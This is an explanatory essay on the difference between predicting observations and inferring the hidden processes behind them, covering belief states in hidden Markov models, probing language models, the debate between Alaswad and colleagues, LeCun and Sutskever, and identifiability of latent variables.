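# Predicting observations and inferring the processes that generate them: the difference and what it means for intelligence

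## What is the difference between predicting observations and inferring the process behind them?

A learning system can learn which observations tend to follow which, and use that to forecast the next one. Alternatively, it can infer the process that produces the observations, including the source's current state and the rules for how that state changes and produces observations. An almanac compiled from centuries of records and a theory of gravitation may both give the position of Mars next month. The theory can also be used to work out how Mars would move if the Sun were lighter, a case that no record contains.

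The distinction is old in statistics and the philosophy of science, but it has become a dispute about artificial intelligence because language models learn by predicting text. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that intelligence may depend less on predicting observations than on inferring the hidden processes that generate them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has taken nearly the opposite view, that predicting the next word well already means understanding the reality that led to it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes his remark and calls the intuition behind it natural but not formal. A formal version needs only a few definitions.

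### States, rules and observations

An observation, x, is whatever the system receives, such as a word, a pixel or a recorded planetary position. A latent state, s, is the condition of the source at a given moment. The system does not observe it directly. The transition rule, P(s′ | s), gives the probability that a source in state s moves to state s′. The emission rule, P(x | s), gives the probability that a source in state s produces observation x. The states and these two rules make up the generative process.

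Statisticians call such a process a hidden Markov model if the next state depends only on the current state and each observation depends only on the state that produced it (Jurafsky and Martin, *Hidden Markov Models*, 2026). Shai and colleagues point out that even under these conditions, a hidden Markov model can represent any source of symbol sequences, provided that the model may have infinitely many states and need not settle into a steady pattern.

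A predictor has a different target:

P(next x | all x so far)

This expression involves only observations, not s, so two people can agree on every one of these probabilities even if they disagree about what the source looks like inside.

### A source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit

Shai and colleagues illustrate the theory with a three-state source. In state S0 it emits a 0 and moves to S1. In S1 it emits a 1 and moves to SR. In SR it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and moves back to S0. For example, it might emit 011010011.

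An observer who knows these rules but has only just started watching should give each state a probability of 1/3, because the source spends a third of its time in each. A belief state is a probability distribution over latent states, given the observations so far. In this example, it always concerns the state that will produce the next bit.

Suppose the first bit is a 1. S0 never emits a 1, so the source was in S1 or SR. S1 always emits a 1 and SR does so half the time, so S1 is twice as likely as SR to have produced the bit. The source has since moved from S1 to SR or from SR to S0, so the observer should now assign probability 2/3 to SR and 1/3 to S0. If the second bit is also a 1, S0 cannot have produced it, so the source was in SR and is now in S0. From then on, the observer always knows which state the source is in.

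The general rule for this reasoning is Bayes' theorem followed by a move. Write b(s) for the belief before observation x arrives and b′(s′) for the belief afterwards:

b′(s′) = ( Σ_s b(s) · P(x | s) · P(s′ | s) ) / ( Σ_s b(s) · P(x | s) )

The sums run over all states. For the first 1, S1 contributes 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3 to SR, and SR contributes 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6 to S0. The denominator is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0. For the second 1, only SR contributes, adding 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3 to S0. The denominator is also 1/3, so S0 has probability 1.

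The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to x before it arrived, so tracking the state also produces predictions. If the observer has the right rules and the right belief, these are the best predictions that the data allow. Updating the belief step by step also takes little computation. A three-state process has about 3.5 billion possible paths through its states over twenty observations, but a couple of hundred operations of updating give the same answer as adding up all those paths.

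Even so, predicting this source requires keeping track of more than running it does. The source is always in one of three states, but an observer who starts out not knowing which one can hold any of seven beliefs about it, three certain and four uncertain. The observer needs to see at most three bits to know the state.

### Equal odds on the next bit, different futures

A belief state fixes the odds on the next observation. The reverse step generally fails, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, emphasise. The three-state source shows why. A belief about it contains two free numbers, since three probabilities must sum to one, while a forecast of the next bit contains only one. Every belief that gives S0 and S1 equal weight yields a forecast of 50/50. Three such beliefs can arise:

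| Bits seen so far | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Chance that the next bit is 1 | Chance that the second bit from now is 1 | Chance that the third bit from now is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The observer makes the same forecast for the next bit in the first row, when it knows nothing about where the source is, and in the last row, when it knows exactly.

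The difference appears one step later. Suppose the next bit is 0. After "10", that 0 means the source is now in S1, so the following bit must be 1. After "01", it means the source is now in S0, so the following bit must be 0. An observer who had kept only the 50/50 forecast could not tell these cases apart.

Predicting the next observation at one moment therefore demands less than predicting the whole future. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Textual Belief States for World Models* that a summary of the past can be enough to predict the next observation but not all later ones. Predicting the next observation again and again is more demanding. Shai and colleagues explain that any difference between two futures may eventually become a difference in the odds on some next symbol, so a predictor that discards it will make worse predictions later. They draw on results in Shalizi and Crutchfield's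 *Computational Mechanics* (2001), which imply that a system that carries only its own memory from step to step must keep everything in the past that bears on the whole future to predict each next step as well as possible. This applies less directly to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they can reread earlier observations at every step.

### Prediction, state tracking and mechanism recovery

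Discussions of what a system has learned often conflate three achievements. Accurate prediction means assigning the right probability to each possible next observation. State tracking means keeping a correct belief state as observations arrive. Mechanism recovery means learning the rules by which latent states change and produce observations, in a form the system can use to answer new questions.

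The three-state source can be predicted without inferring the process behind it. Its last three bits always reveal its current state, and only six three-bit strings ever occur, so a lookup table with six rows can predict every bit from the fourth onwards as well as possible. After 010 or 011 the next bit is 0, after 100 or 110 it is 1, and after 001 or 101 the two are equally likely. The table contains no transition or emission rules. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the same point with tic-tac-toe. A program could predict the next board without error by looking up every sequence of moves, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

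Once three bits have arrived from this source, the table's three possible answers match the three states one to one, so a defender of prediction can fairly say that relabeling the answers turns the table into a state tracker. This does not work for every source. For example, a source might emit two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. Both random bits have even odds, so the odds alone do not show which of the two comes next.

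Relabelling would not supply the mechanism either. Suppose the source changes and emits two random bits per cycle instead of one. Someone who has the rules can add a fourth state and calculate as before. The table has no row for 000 or 111, which now occur, and it doesn't show which of the old rows still hold. Likewise, a list of the seven beliefs, with the bit that leads from each to the next, would track the state of the original source without error but would not help anyone track the altered one.

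Knowing the mechanism is also different from tracking its state. The observer in the worked example had the complete rules from the start but still began by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each state. Shai and colleagues distinguish between learning the structure of the source and using the data so far to infer which state it is in.

The standard theory of hidden Markov models has a similar division. Jurafsky and Martin present three problems from a 1989 tutorial by the engineer Lawrence Rabiner: computing the probability of a sequence of observations, finding the most probable sequence of states behind it, and learning the rules from observations. The rules are given in the first two problems, and the set of states is given in the third. A system that learns from raw data alone starts without the rules or the set of states. It also faces the problem that different processes can produce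 exactly the same observations.

The phrase "world model" blurs these distinctions because researchers use it to mean different things. Two researchers could agree on everything a network does and still disagree about whether it has a world model. Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave aside the effects of actions. Alaswad and colleagues require both a state and a rule for how actions change it. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats understanding a process as inverting it to recover the latent variables from the data.

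### Next-token prediction, representations and probes

Language models receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which actually came next receives a higher probability. Developers call the main stage of this training pre-training, and CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, uses it as the starting point for explaining how such models work. The quantity that training maximises is the sum, over all positions in the text, of

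log P(next token | earlier tokens)

As Alaswad and colleagues stress, this objective involves only observed sequences. Nothing in it explicitly rewards a match with the process behind them.

The lowest possible average loss on the three-state source is one third of a bit per symbol, because two of every three bits are certain and add no loss, while the random one adds one bit. The six-row table and an observer who has the full rules both reach that figure after the first few symbols. Because their losses then match, anyone who wants to know which kind of predictor a network has become must ask it new questions or look inside it.

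A trained network's representation is the set of numbers it uses to encode its input. It is distinct from the latent state, which belongs to the source, and from the belief state, which follows mathematically from the source's rules and the observations so far, whether or not any system computes it. The representation is produced by training and may or may not correspond to either state.

Calling a component of a system its "latent state" does not guarantee that it represents the true state of the environment. Gao and colleagues use separate symbols for this learned summary and the true state. They prove that if the part of the system that makes predictions can also read the full history, the system can predict optimally even when the summary is a constant that carries no information, because it can ignore the summary and predict from the history. If the predictor can use the history only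 through the summary, perfect prediction does guarantee that the summary holds everything relevant to the next observation.

Researchers usually examine a representation with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from it. To test for a belief state, they compute the correct belief for each input with the update formula above, record the network's internal numbers on the same input, and fit a simple function, usually a linear one, that predicts the belief from those numbers. An accurate fit on new inputs shows that the network's numbers contain the information in a form that a simple function can recover. Balcells and colleagues obtained such fits in large language models.

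An accurate probe does not show that training put the information in the network. The last three bits of the 0-1-random source determine its state, so a flexible enough probe could work out the state from any network that stores those bits. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) fitted probes to small transformers and found that they read the belief state from untrained networks about as well as from trained ones. To guard against this, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input.

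The network may also not use the information that the probe finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted an ordinary least-squares probe that recovered the belief state of a small transformer almost perfectly. But when they altered the network's internal numbers along the directions the probe had picked out, the predictions barely changed. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the belief less closely, but altering the numbers along its directions did steer the predictions. A convincing test of state tracking therefore includes changing the represented belief and checking that the network's predictions shift to those the new belief implies.

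## Why do some hold that intelligence depends on inferring hidden processes, and why do others think prediction is enough?

Both sides start from the view that text records part of what people do and how things change. Alaswad and colleagues call this text a lossy projection of the states of the world, and Sutskever has also called it a projection of the world. The two sides disagree about what a system has to learn to predict that text well.

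### The argument for inferring states

Alaswad and colleagues call their position Latent Dynamics Inference, where "dynamics" means the rules by which latent states change. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Text is a partial and lossy trace of states that change as people act and events occur. This is an empirical claim that hardly anyone disputes.
2. Next-token prediction teaches a model how pieces of text relate to one another, without requiring it to recover the states behind them. The second half follows from the form of the training objective. Whether models recover the states anyway is an empirical question.
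3. Reliable reasoning about long plans, changing situations and interventions (setting something from outside instead of only watching it) needs a mapping from text to states, along with rules for updating those states. This is also empirical, unless one simply defines reasoning that way.
4. Therefore a model that has learned only to predict text will tend to be unreliable at such reasoning.

Alaswad and colleagues go further and make a claim about intelligence in general. They usually hedge it with "may", but in one passage they write without qualification that intelligence emerges from modelling hidden processes and not from modelling observations.

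Their main example is the sentence "He dropped the glass, and it shattered." They map it to a state in which the glass is intact and in someone's hand, an action (letting go), and a new state in which the glass is broken and on the floor. The sentence doesn't mention the floor or the glass being intact. A reader infers both from knowing about glasses, and may be wrong, since the glass could have landed in a sink. The reader can then use the inferred state to answer questions that the sentence leaves open, such as whether the glass will still hold water.

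The example shows what a mapping from text to states would provide, but it doesn't show that a predictor lacks one. If the story continues with someone fetching a broom, a model that predicted the broom may have represented the shards of the dropped glass, or it may only have been trained on many stories in which brooms follow broken glasses.

Alaswad and colleagues also list what text tends to leave out: exact quantities such as speeds and forces, simultaneous events, and what people privately perceive. The glass sentence omits all three. They think language reliably conveys causes, the order of events, intentions and social norms, so they expect models that learn from text to be better at abstract and causal relations than at precise quantities or perception. This is slightly at odds with their complaint that language models are poor at causal reasoning. If text conveys causes well, that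 weakness would have to come mainly from how the models learn rather than from what the text omits.

Sutskever answers the point about omissions by arguing that enough text makes up for much of what any one sentence leaves out. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, he observed that networks trained without images still place red closer to orange than to blue. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he thinks that visual information "slowly leaks in through text". People hear about a billion words in a lifetime, while networks can learn from trillions, so he thinks more text can substitute for images, and he sees no sharp line between what text can and cannot teach. His example concerns which colours resemble each other, the kind of relation that Alaswad and colleagues expect text to convey. It doesn't show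 that text also conveys exact distances or forces.

Their larger concession is that researchers using probes have found representations of object states, spatial relations and simple physical regularities in language models. But they object that nothing in the training objective forces these representations to be causally consistent, to update correctly as things change, or to follow the real transition rules. They expect that whatever structure the models have will be fragile outside familiar domains.

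Training can produce things that its objective does not specify, so the argument depends on measuring what the system has learned. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone working on a maths problem is thinking about neither. Likewise, he argues, next-token prediction shaped the network but does not describe what happens inside it. He cites Anthropic researchers who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it encodes its position in the line as a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating such curves. The analogy with evolution shows that a system trained to predict text may know about more than text. However, evolution has also produced plenty of crude rules of thumb,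 so the analogy does not show that prediction leads to a faithful model of the world.

In an experiment, Alaswad and colleagues had a language model turn the written rules of a simple game into a working simulator, so they agree that language models can sometimes map text to states. They think the difficulty is keeping the state correct over a long interaction, and they argue for this partly with a formula.

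### Do errors compound with every word?

A language model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and reading the result before choosing the next one. Alaswad and colleagues argue that mistakes accumulate in this process, so that the probability of remaining on a valid line of reasoning falls as pⁿ, where p is the chance that each step is sound and n is the number of steps. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made the same argument before them. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) writes e for the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

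P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that language models of this kind are "doomed", and repeated this at a New York University seminar in September 2025 (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). If the error rate e is 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) uses this figure to introduce the argument. At 1,000 tokens (around 750 English words), the chance falls to about one in 23,000. Language models routinely write correct programs longer than that, so either their error rate is far below 1% or something else in the formula is wrong.

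The worry behind the formula is reasonable, because a model is trained to predict the next word of text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue text that it produced itself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a model that is annotating a chess game and writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books do not make that mistake, so the model is now continuing a kind of text it never saw in training. If it treats the false statement as true, its later moves will make less and less sense. A participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that unfamiliar text need not be incoherent or false. Drifting away from the training data therefore creates a risk of error but does not determine how large that risk is.

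Getting from this risk to pⁿ requires assuming that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever came before, and that no error is ever repaired. LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption when he made the argument in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

*Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes replacing the single error rate with two. A few key tokens carry the sense of a passage, and the rest are easy. With k key tokens among n, the formula becomes

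P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 tokens are key and have an error rate of 1%, while the others go wrong once in 100,000 times. The whole answer is then correct about 60% of the time, which is much better, but the formula still multiplies independent chances. If a text of 2,000 tokens has 100 key ones, the probability drops to 36%, and it keeps falling exponentially as the text grows. Having two error rates helps with very long texts only if key tokens become rarer as the text grows and errors on the others are negligible.

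Repair changes the result more fundamentally. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. The chance that it is on track after many steps no longer shrinks towards zero. It settles at

r / (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%. Even if r is only 0.1%, it is 9%, however long the text. The pⁿ formula is the special case in which r is zero. It gives the probability that a model never makes a mistake, but most purposes only require the final answer to be right.

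The evidence on how large r is in practice is mixed. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes correction in the middle of an answer as routine. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the older worry that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. A model of this kind cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write that the earlier statement was wrong and continue from there. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when told that it came from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. It also reports that inserting the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that these models have much of the ability needed to correct themselves but often fail to use it.

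Alaswad and colleagues argue that a system with an explicit state avoids compounding errors, because new evidence from the environment can correct the state. The benefit comes from the new evidence. A learned transition rule also accumulates errors when it runs for a thousand steps on its own outputs. A language model can also correct itself if it reads the result of each action before choosing the next one. The compounding argument is therefore a reason to give a system feedback and teach it to notice its mistakes, but it doesn't show that a system needs an explicit state to use feedback or notice mistakes.

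### The argument that good prediction requires understanding

Sutskever has made the opposing case in interviews and not in a formal paper. It can also be put as four steps:

1. What people write depends on events, thoughts and motives that the text does not spell out. Alaswad and colleagues agree.
2. A system cannot predict some words really well without working out those hidden causes. How far this is true depends on the text, on how good the prediction has to be, and on whether a shortcut exists.
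3. Training on enough text brings networks to that level of prediction. This is empirical.
4. Therefore the networks come to represent the process that produced the text, and to that extent they understand it. The last part depends on what "understand" means.

Sutskever's best-known illustration is a mystery novel, which he described in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. A reader who has followed the clues closely might narrow the suspects to two or three people. Sutskever reasons that if a network can do the same, it must have understood something significant about the plot. He called this an "intuitive argument" and said that understanding is a nebulous concept. Next-word prediction appeals to him because researchers can measure it exactly and work to improve it.

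The word that names the culprit in the novel depends on hidden facts, but a network could also predict it fairly well by other means. It might learn that the culprit is rarely the first suspect, or have read reviews that give the ending away. Working out the real solution also reduces the training loss very little. If there are eight equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit reduces the loss on one word by three bits. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.00003 bits per token, or slightly more if the solution also helps predict the pages that follow. A network can improve its average score much more by learning grammar and common phrases first. Sutskever's argument is therefore about what remains to be learned after these easier gains run out, and it requires training to continue that far.

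Sutskever does have an example of prediction uncovering a hidden variable. Before the first GPT model, he and his colleagues at OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. He told Huang that one of its artificial neurons came to track whether the review was favourable. The reviewer's attitude is hidden, but it affects which characters are likely to follow, so a network predicts better if it represents that attitude. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes Sutskever's general conclusion that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". The review experiment supports a narrower claim, because it found a representation of one hidden variable, not of the rules by which reviewers form and express opinions.

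Sutskever has also made a claim that does require the rules. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a good enough predictor could work out how people's thoughts and feelings produce their behaviour. He said one could then ask it what an exceptionally wise person would do, even if no such person had ever existed, and it should be able to extrapolate "to a pretty decent degree". Because this case is outside the data, closely matching the training text would not be enough to show that the answer was right.

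In a second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he stressed that existing models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, but who will have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He still described the training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". His criticism is compatible with his earlier position, which concerned what ideal prediction would require rather than what training has achieved. But it makes the third step of his argument, that enough text gets networks to the necessary level, look weaker than it did in 2023.

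Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, supports the second step by pointing out that text can be harder to predict than to produce. For example, a line of text might give a number followed by its two prime factors, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. Its author only had to multiply 89 by 97, but someone who has read just the first number must factor it to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring the result is infeasible by any known method on ordinary computers. His other example uses a hash function, which turns any phrase into a string of characters and is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Someone can easily publish the hash of a phrase followed by the phrase itself, but a reader would have to reverse the function to predict the phrase from the hash. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need to be more intelligent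 than the source it predicts.

The hash also shows that knowing the process may not be enough for prediction. The function can be public, so that the reader knows exactly how the author produced the text. Bayes' theorem still defines the right belief about the phrase, but no one can compute it if the phrase is long and unpredictable. A lookup table for the 0-1-random source, by contrast, predicts without the mechanism.

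A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that a task's difficulty reveals little about what a system will learn from attempting it. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but we can't conclude much about their abilities from the attempt. Networks have limited resources and will use them where they reduce error most, so they will probably not learn to predict hashes and will instead assign every character the same probability. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who think a system trained on human text cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. His examples refute that view, because the objective still rewards improvement beyond the human level. But they do not show how much of the available improvement a real network will achieve, or whether it will do so by modelling the world.

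### Perception as inference to hidden causes

The idea that a mind must infer causes from limited evidence is much older than language models. The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perceptions are conclusions people unconsciously draw from the stimulation of their senses. When light reaches the eye, for example, the brain works out what objects probably produced it. Helmholtz wondered whether "conclusion" was the right word for something so unlike conscious reasoning.

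Many neuroscientists now hold a version of this idea called predictive processing. In this view, the brain has a model of what might be causing its sensations, uses it to predict the next ones, and adjusts its beliefs or the model itself when the predictions fail. Predicting observations and inferring their causes are then parts of a single activity. Alexander gives the example of meeting a tiger, where the best way to predict the coming sights, sounds and pain is to know that tigers pounce. He therefore thinks that if having learned by prediction counts against a language model, it counts against people too.

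Researchers who accept this general picture disagree about what the brain's model represents. In *Literal Perceptual Inference*, the philosopher Alex Kiefer takes literally Helmholtz's claim that perception is inference. He defines inference as changing one's beliefs, or one's confidence in them, as little as possible while making the whole set explain more and fit together better. He argues that several computational models of perception do this, and that a lack of conscious awareness is no reason to deny that they make inferences.

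Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, argue that brains learn such models to act, not only to understand. They simulate a vertical finger controlled by an agent that expects it to be horizontal. If the agent can move the finger, it does so until its prediction comes true. If it cannot, its belief about the angle settles halfway between the true position and the preferred one. This bias produces the movement when the finger is free to move, but it would be useless to an observer who only wanted to know where the finger was. They also stress that the hidden states in an organism's model need not resemble those in the world. For example, a person may believe "I am writing this sentence" while muscle forces produce the movement. Others go further and deny that the brain represents the world at all, a debate that Pezzulo and colleagues set aside.

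A system can predict and act successfully with a model whose hidden states differ from the real ones. Finding that a language model has some internal model of its data therefore only partly supports Sutskever's view. Researchers would also have to check whether the internal model's states and rules correspond to those of the process that generated the data, and whether any mismatch matters for the questions the language model has to answer.

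### What would decide between the two arguments

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means, which experiments cannot settle. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Sutskever suggested judging computers by whether they can do the things people do. By that standard, a system that does them all is intelligent, however it works inside. Someone who reserves the word for systems that infer hidden processes will also need evidence about how the system works.

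Researchers can test the rest by generating data from a source whose states and rules they know, training a network only to predict the data, and checking whether the network represents the states and uses them. If it reliably does both, the lack of an explicit requirement in the training objective matters much less than Alaswad and colleagues suggest. If networks predict almost perfectly without representing the states, Sutskever's argument would be seriously weakened. A network that predicts badly and fails to represent the states would be little evidence against him, because his claim is only about good prediction. A fair test of his view therefore has to specify in advance how close to the best possible score the network must come.

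A second test is to change the source after training. In the glass example, one could ask what happens if the floor is covered with thick foam, or if gravity is a tenth as strong. A network that has learned separate rules for falling and breaking should be able to change one rule and keep the other, whereas a network that relies on familiar sequences of words should get worse as the cases become less familiar. For language models, the test works only if the changed case is absent from the training text, which is hard to guarantee when that text contains trillions of words.

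Neither test would show that prediction is the best way to learn a process. Alaswad and colleagues suggest adding objectives that directly reward a model for tracking objects over long texts or for predicting the results of hypothetical interventions. A fair comparison would train models with and without these objectives, using the same data and computing power, and then test them on altered sources. But Alaswad and colleagues admit that different states can produce the same text, so even a system built to infer states from text may be unable to tell which state is the true one.

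## Do observations determine the process that produced them?

In general, observations do not determine the process that produced them, even if there are infinitely many of them. Two processes with different latent states and rules can give every sequence of observations the same probability. Statisticians call such processes observationally equivalent, and no method can tell them apart from the observations alone. Alaswad and colleagues, whose proposal faces this problem, call it structural and doubt that more text alone would solve it.

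### Two coin machines

Suppose two sealed machines each print a long string of heads and tails. Machine A tosses a fair coin. Machine B contains one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Before every toss it secretly picks one of the two, with equal probability. Its chance of heads is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

Machine B makes a new pick each time, so its tosses are independent, as machine A's are. Any string of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ from either machine, and a predictor that always answers 50% gives the correct probability for both.

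The machines still differ inside, because only machine B has a picker that selects a coin. After machine B prints a head, an observer who knows how it works should be 90% confident that it used the first coin. If someone jammed the picker on that coin, the machine would print heads 90% of the time. Causal models raise the same difficulty, since two models with different causal relationships can have the same joint distribution.

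A small change to machine B would let an observer distinguish it from machine A. Suppose machine B keeps each coin for two tosses, and the observer knows when it picks again. Two heads in a row from the same coin now have probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, instead of 0.25 for a fair coin. This rules out machine A but does not determine what is inside machine B. A machine that uses an always-heads coin 39% of the time, and a coin with an 18% chance of heads otherwise, gives the same probabilities for every pair. If each coin stays for three tosses, three heads have probability 0.365 for machine B and 0.394 for the alternative. Three tosses per coin are enough to determine both biases and how often the machine picks each coin, but only if the observer already knows that there are exactly two coins.

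The 0-1-random source can also be rebuilt without changing the probability of any string of bits. One could replace SR, the state that emits the random bit, with two states, one that always emits 0 and one that always emits 1, and let S1 move to either with equal probability. But knowing the current state of this four-state version is always enough to predict the next bit, whereas knowing that the original is in SR is not.

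The statisticians David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans studied this problem in 1957 for models in which each state always produces the same observation, as in the four-state version. When both models are known, equivalence is easy to check. Two hidden Markov models with m and n states are equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of up to m + n − 1 observations, so for the coin machines it is enough to check sequences of up to two tosses. A learner has a harder task, because it has at best the probabilities of the observations and must infer a model from them.

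These examples limit what Sutskever's argument can establish. A network that perfectly predicts a coin machine's output cannot learn from that output which machine produced it, so perfect prediction does not guarantee that a network represents the true process. A system designed to infer latent states could not identify the machine from its output either. Whether equivalent processes differ in any real sense is a separate, philosophical question.

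### Rotating the latent variables

A latent state often has several parts, or latent variables. Imagine a program that draws grey discs. One variable, z₁, sets the size of the disc and another, z₂, sets its brightness. The program draws each independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) ∝ exp( −(z₁² + z₂²) / 2 )

This depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees, combined with a reflection, gives two new variables:

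u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A second program could therefore draw u₁ and u₂, convert them to a size and a brightness, and produce the same distribution of pictures. In that program, raising u₁ makes the disc larger and brighter, and raising u₂ makes it larger and dimmer. Other angles would also work, so infinitely many programs fit the pictures.

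The rotation loses no information, because u₁ and u₂ determine z₁ and z₂, so a predictor could use either pair. But making the disc larger without changing its brightness requires changing only one number in the first program and both numbers in the second, in a proportion that the pictures do not reveal.

Independent component analysis (ICA), a branch of statistics, tries to undo such mixing and recover independent latent variables. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that it can succeed when each observation is a weighted sum of latent variables that are not Gaussian. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this result does not extend to nonlinear mixing, because many different sets of independent variables can then explain the same observations.

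Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended this result to machine learning. A disentangled representation is one in which each number tracks a single factor, such as size or brightness. Their theorem covers any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, Gaussian or not. The proof builds an alternative set of variables in four steps:

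1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has that percentile on a bell curve.
3. Rotate these Gaussian variables so that each new one depends on all the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, to return to the original distributions.

For example, if two variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and step 3 uses the 45-degree formula above, the state (0.5, 0.5) stays the same, but (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82). Changing one original variable changes both new ones, although the new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old.

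A method that uses only the observations cannot determine which set of factors is the true one, so a representation that is disentangled for one process is entangled for the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method can succeed only if it has an inductive bias towards some solutions and the data come from a process that suits this bias. They add that real processes may well have structure that a method could exploit. But when they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, the random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

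### What restores identifiability

A feature of a process is identifiable if the distribution of observations determines it, either exactly or up to a stated class of changes. Some of these changes are harmless, such as swapping the names of the two coins. An unknown rotation is more serious, although someone with a few labelled examples could undo it with a linear probe. Researchers have found several ways to narrow the possibilities, each of which adds either an assumption about the process or a new kind of data.

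One way to identify the latent variables is to assume that they are not Gaussian. If size and brightness are each spread evenly over a range, their joint values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the coordinates of a diamond are not independent, because a point at the extreme of one coordinate must be at the middle of the other. Only the original axes give independent variables, apart from changes of order, sign and scale, which is why linear ICA works. The assumption is not enough in the nonlinear case, because the four-step construction bends the diamond back into a square.

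A learner can use changes over time to separate even Gaussian variables. Suppose the discs appear in a video where size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, and brightness changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The size in one frame gives no information about the brightness in the next, but u₁ in one frame has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with u₂ in the next. A learner that looks for variables that are uncorrelated with each other across frames can therefore reject the rotated pair. If size and brightness changed equally slowly, this correlation would be zero and the learner could no longer tell the two pairs apart.

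An auxiliary variable is extra information that comes with each observation, such as the time of day or the camera that took the picture. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that an auxiliary variable can make nonlinear ICA solvable if the latent variables are independent once its value is known and it affects them in enough different ways. Suppose a second camera films discs whose sizes have a variance of 4 instead of 1, while brightness is as before. The rotated variables are independent for the first camera, but for the second they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Data from several environments help for the same reason, because an alternative explanation has to fit all of them.

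Sparsity is the assumption that each cause affects only a few latent variables. If a button changes only the size of the disc, it affects one variable in the original description and two in the rotated one, so a learner that prefers fewer connections will choose the original. *World Action Verifier* (2026) adapts a theorem by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues that relies on sparsity. Under its assumptions, a learner can recover each latent variable, except for the variables' order and a possibly nonlinear change of scale in each. A learner that prefers fewer connections will find the true variables only if the real connections are sparse in the right pattern.

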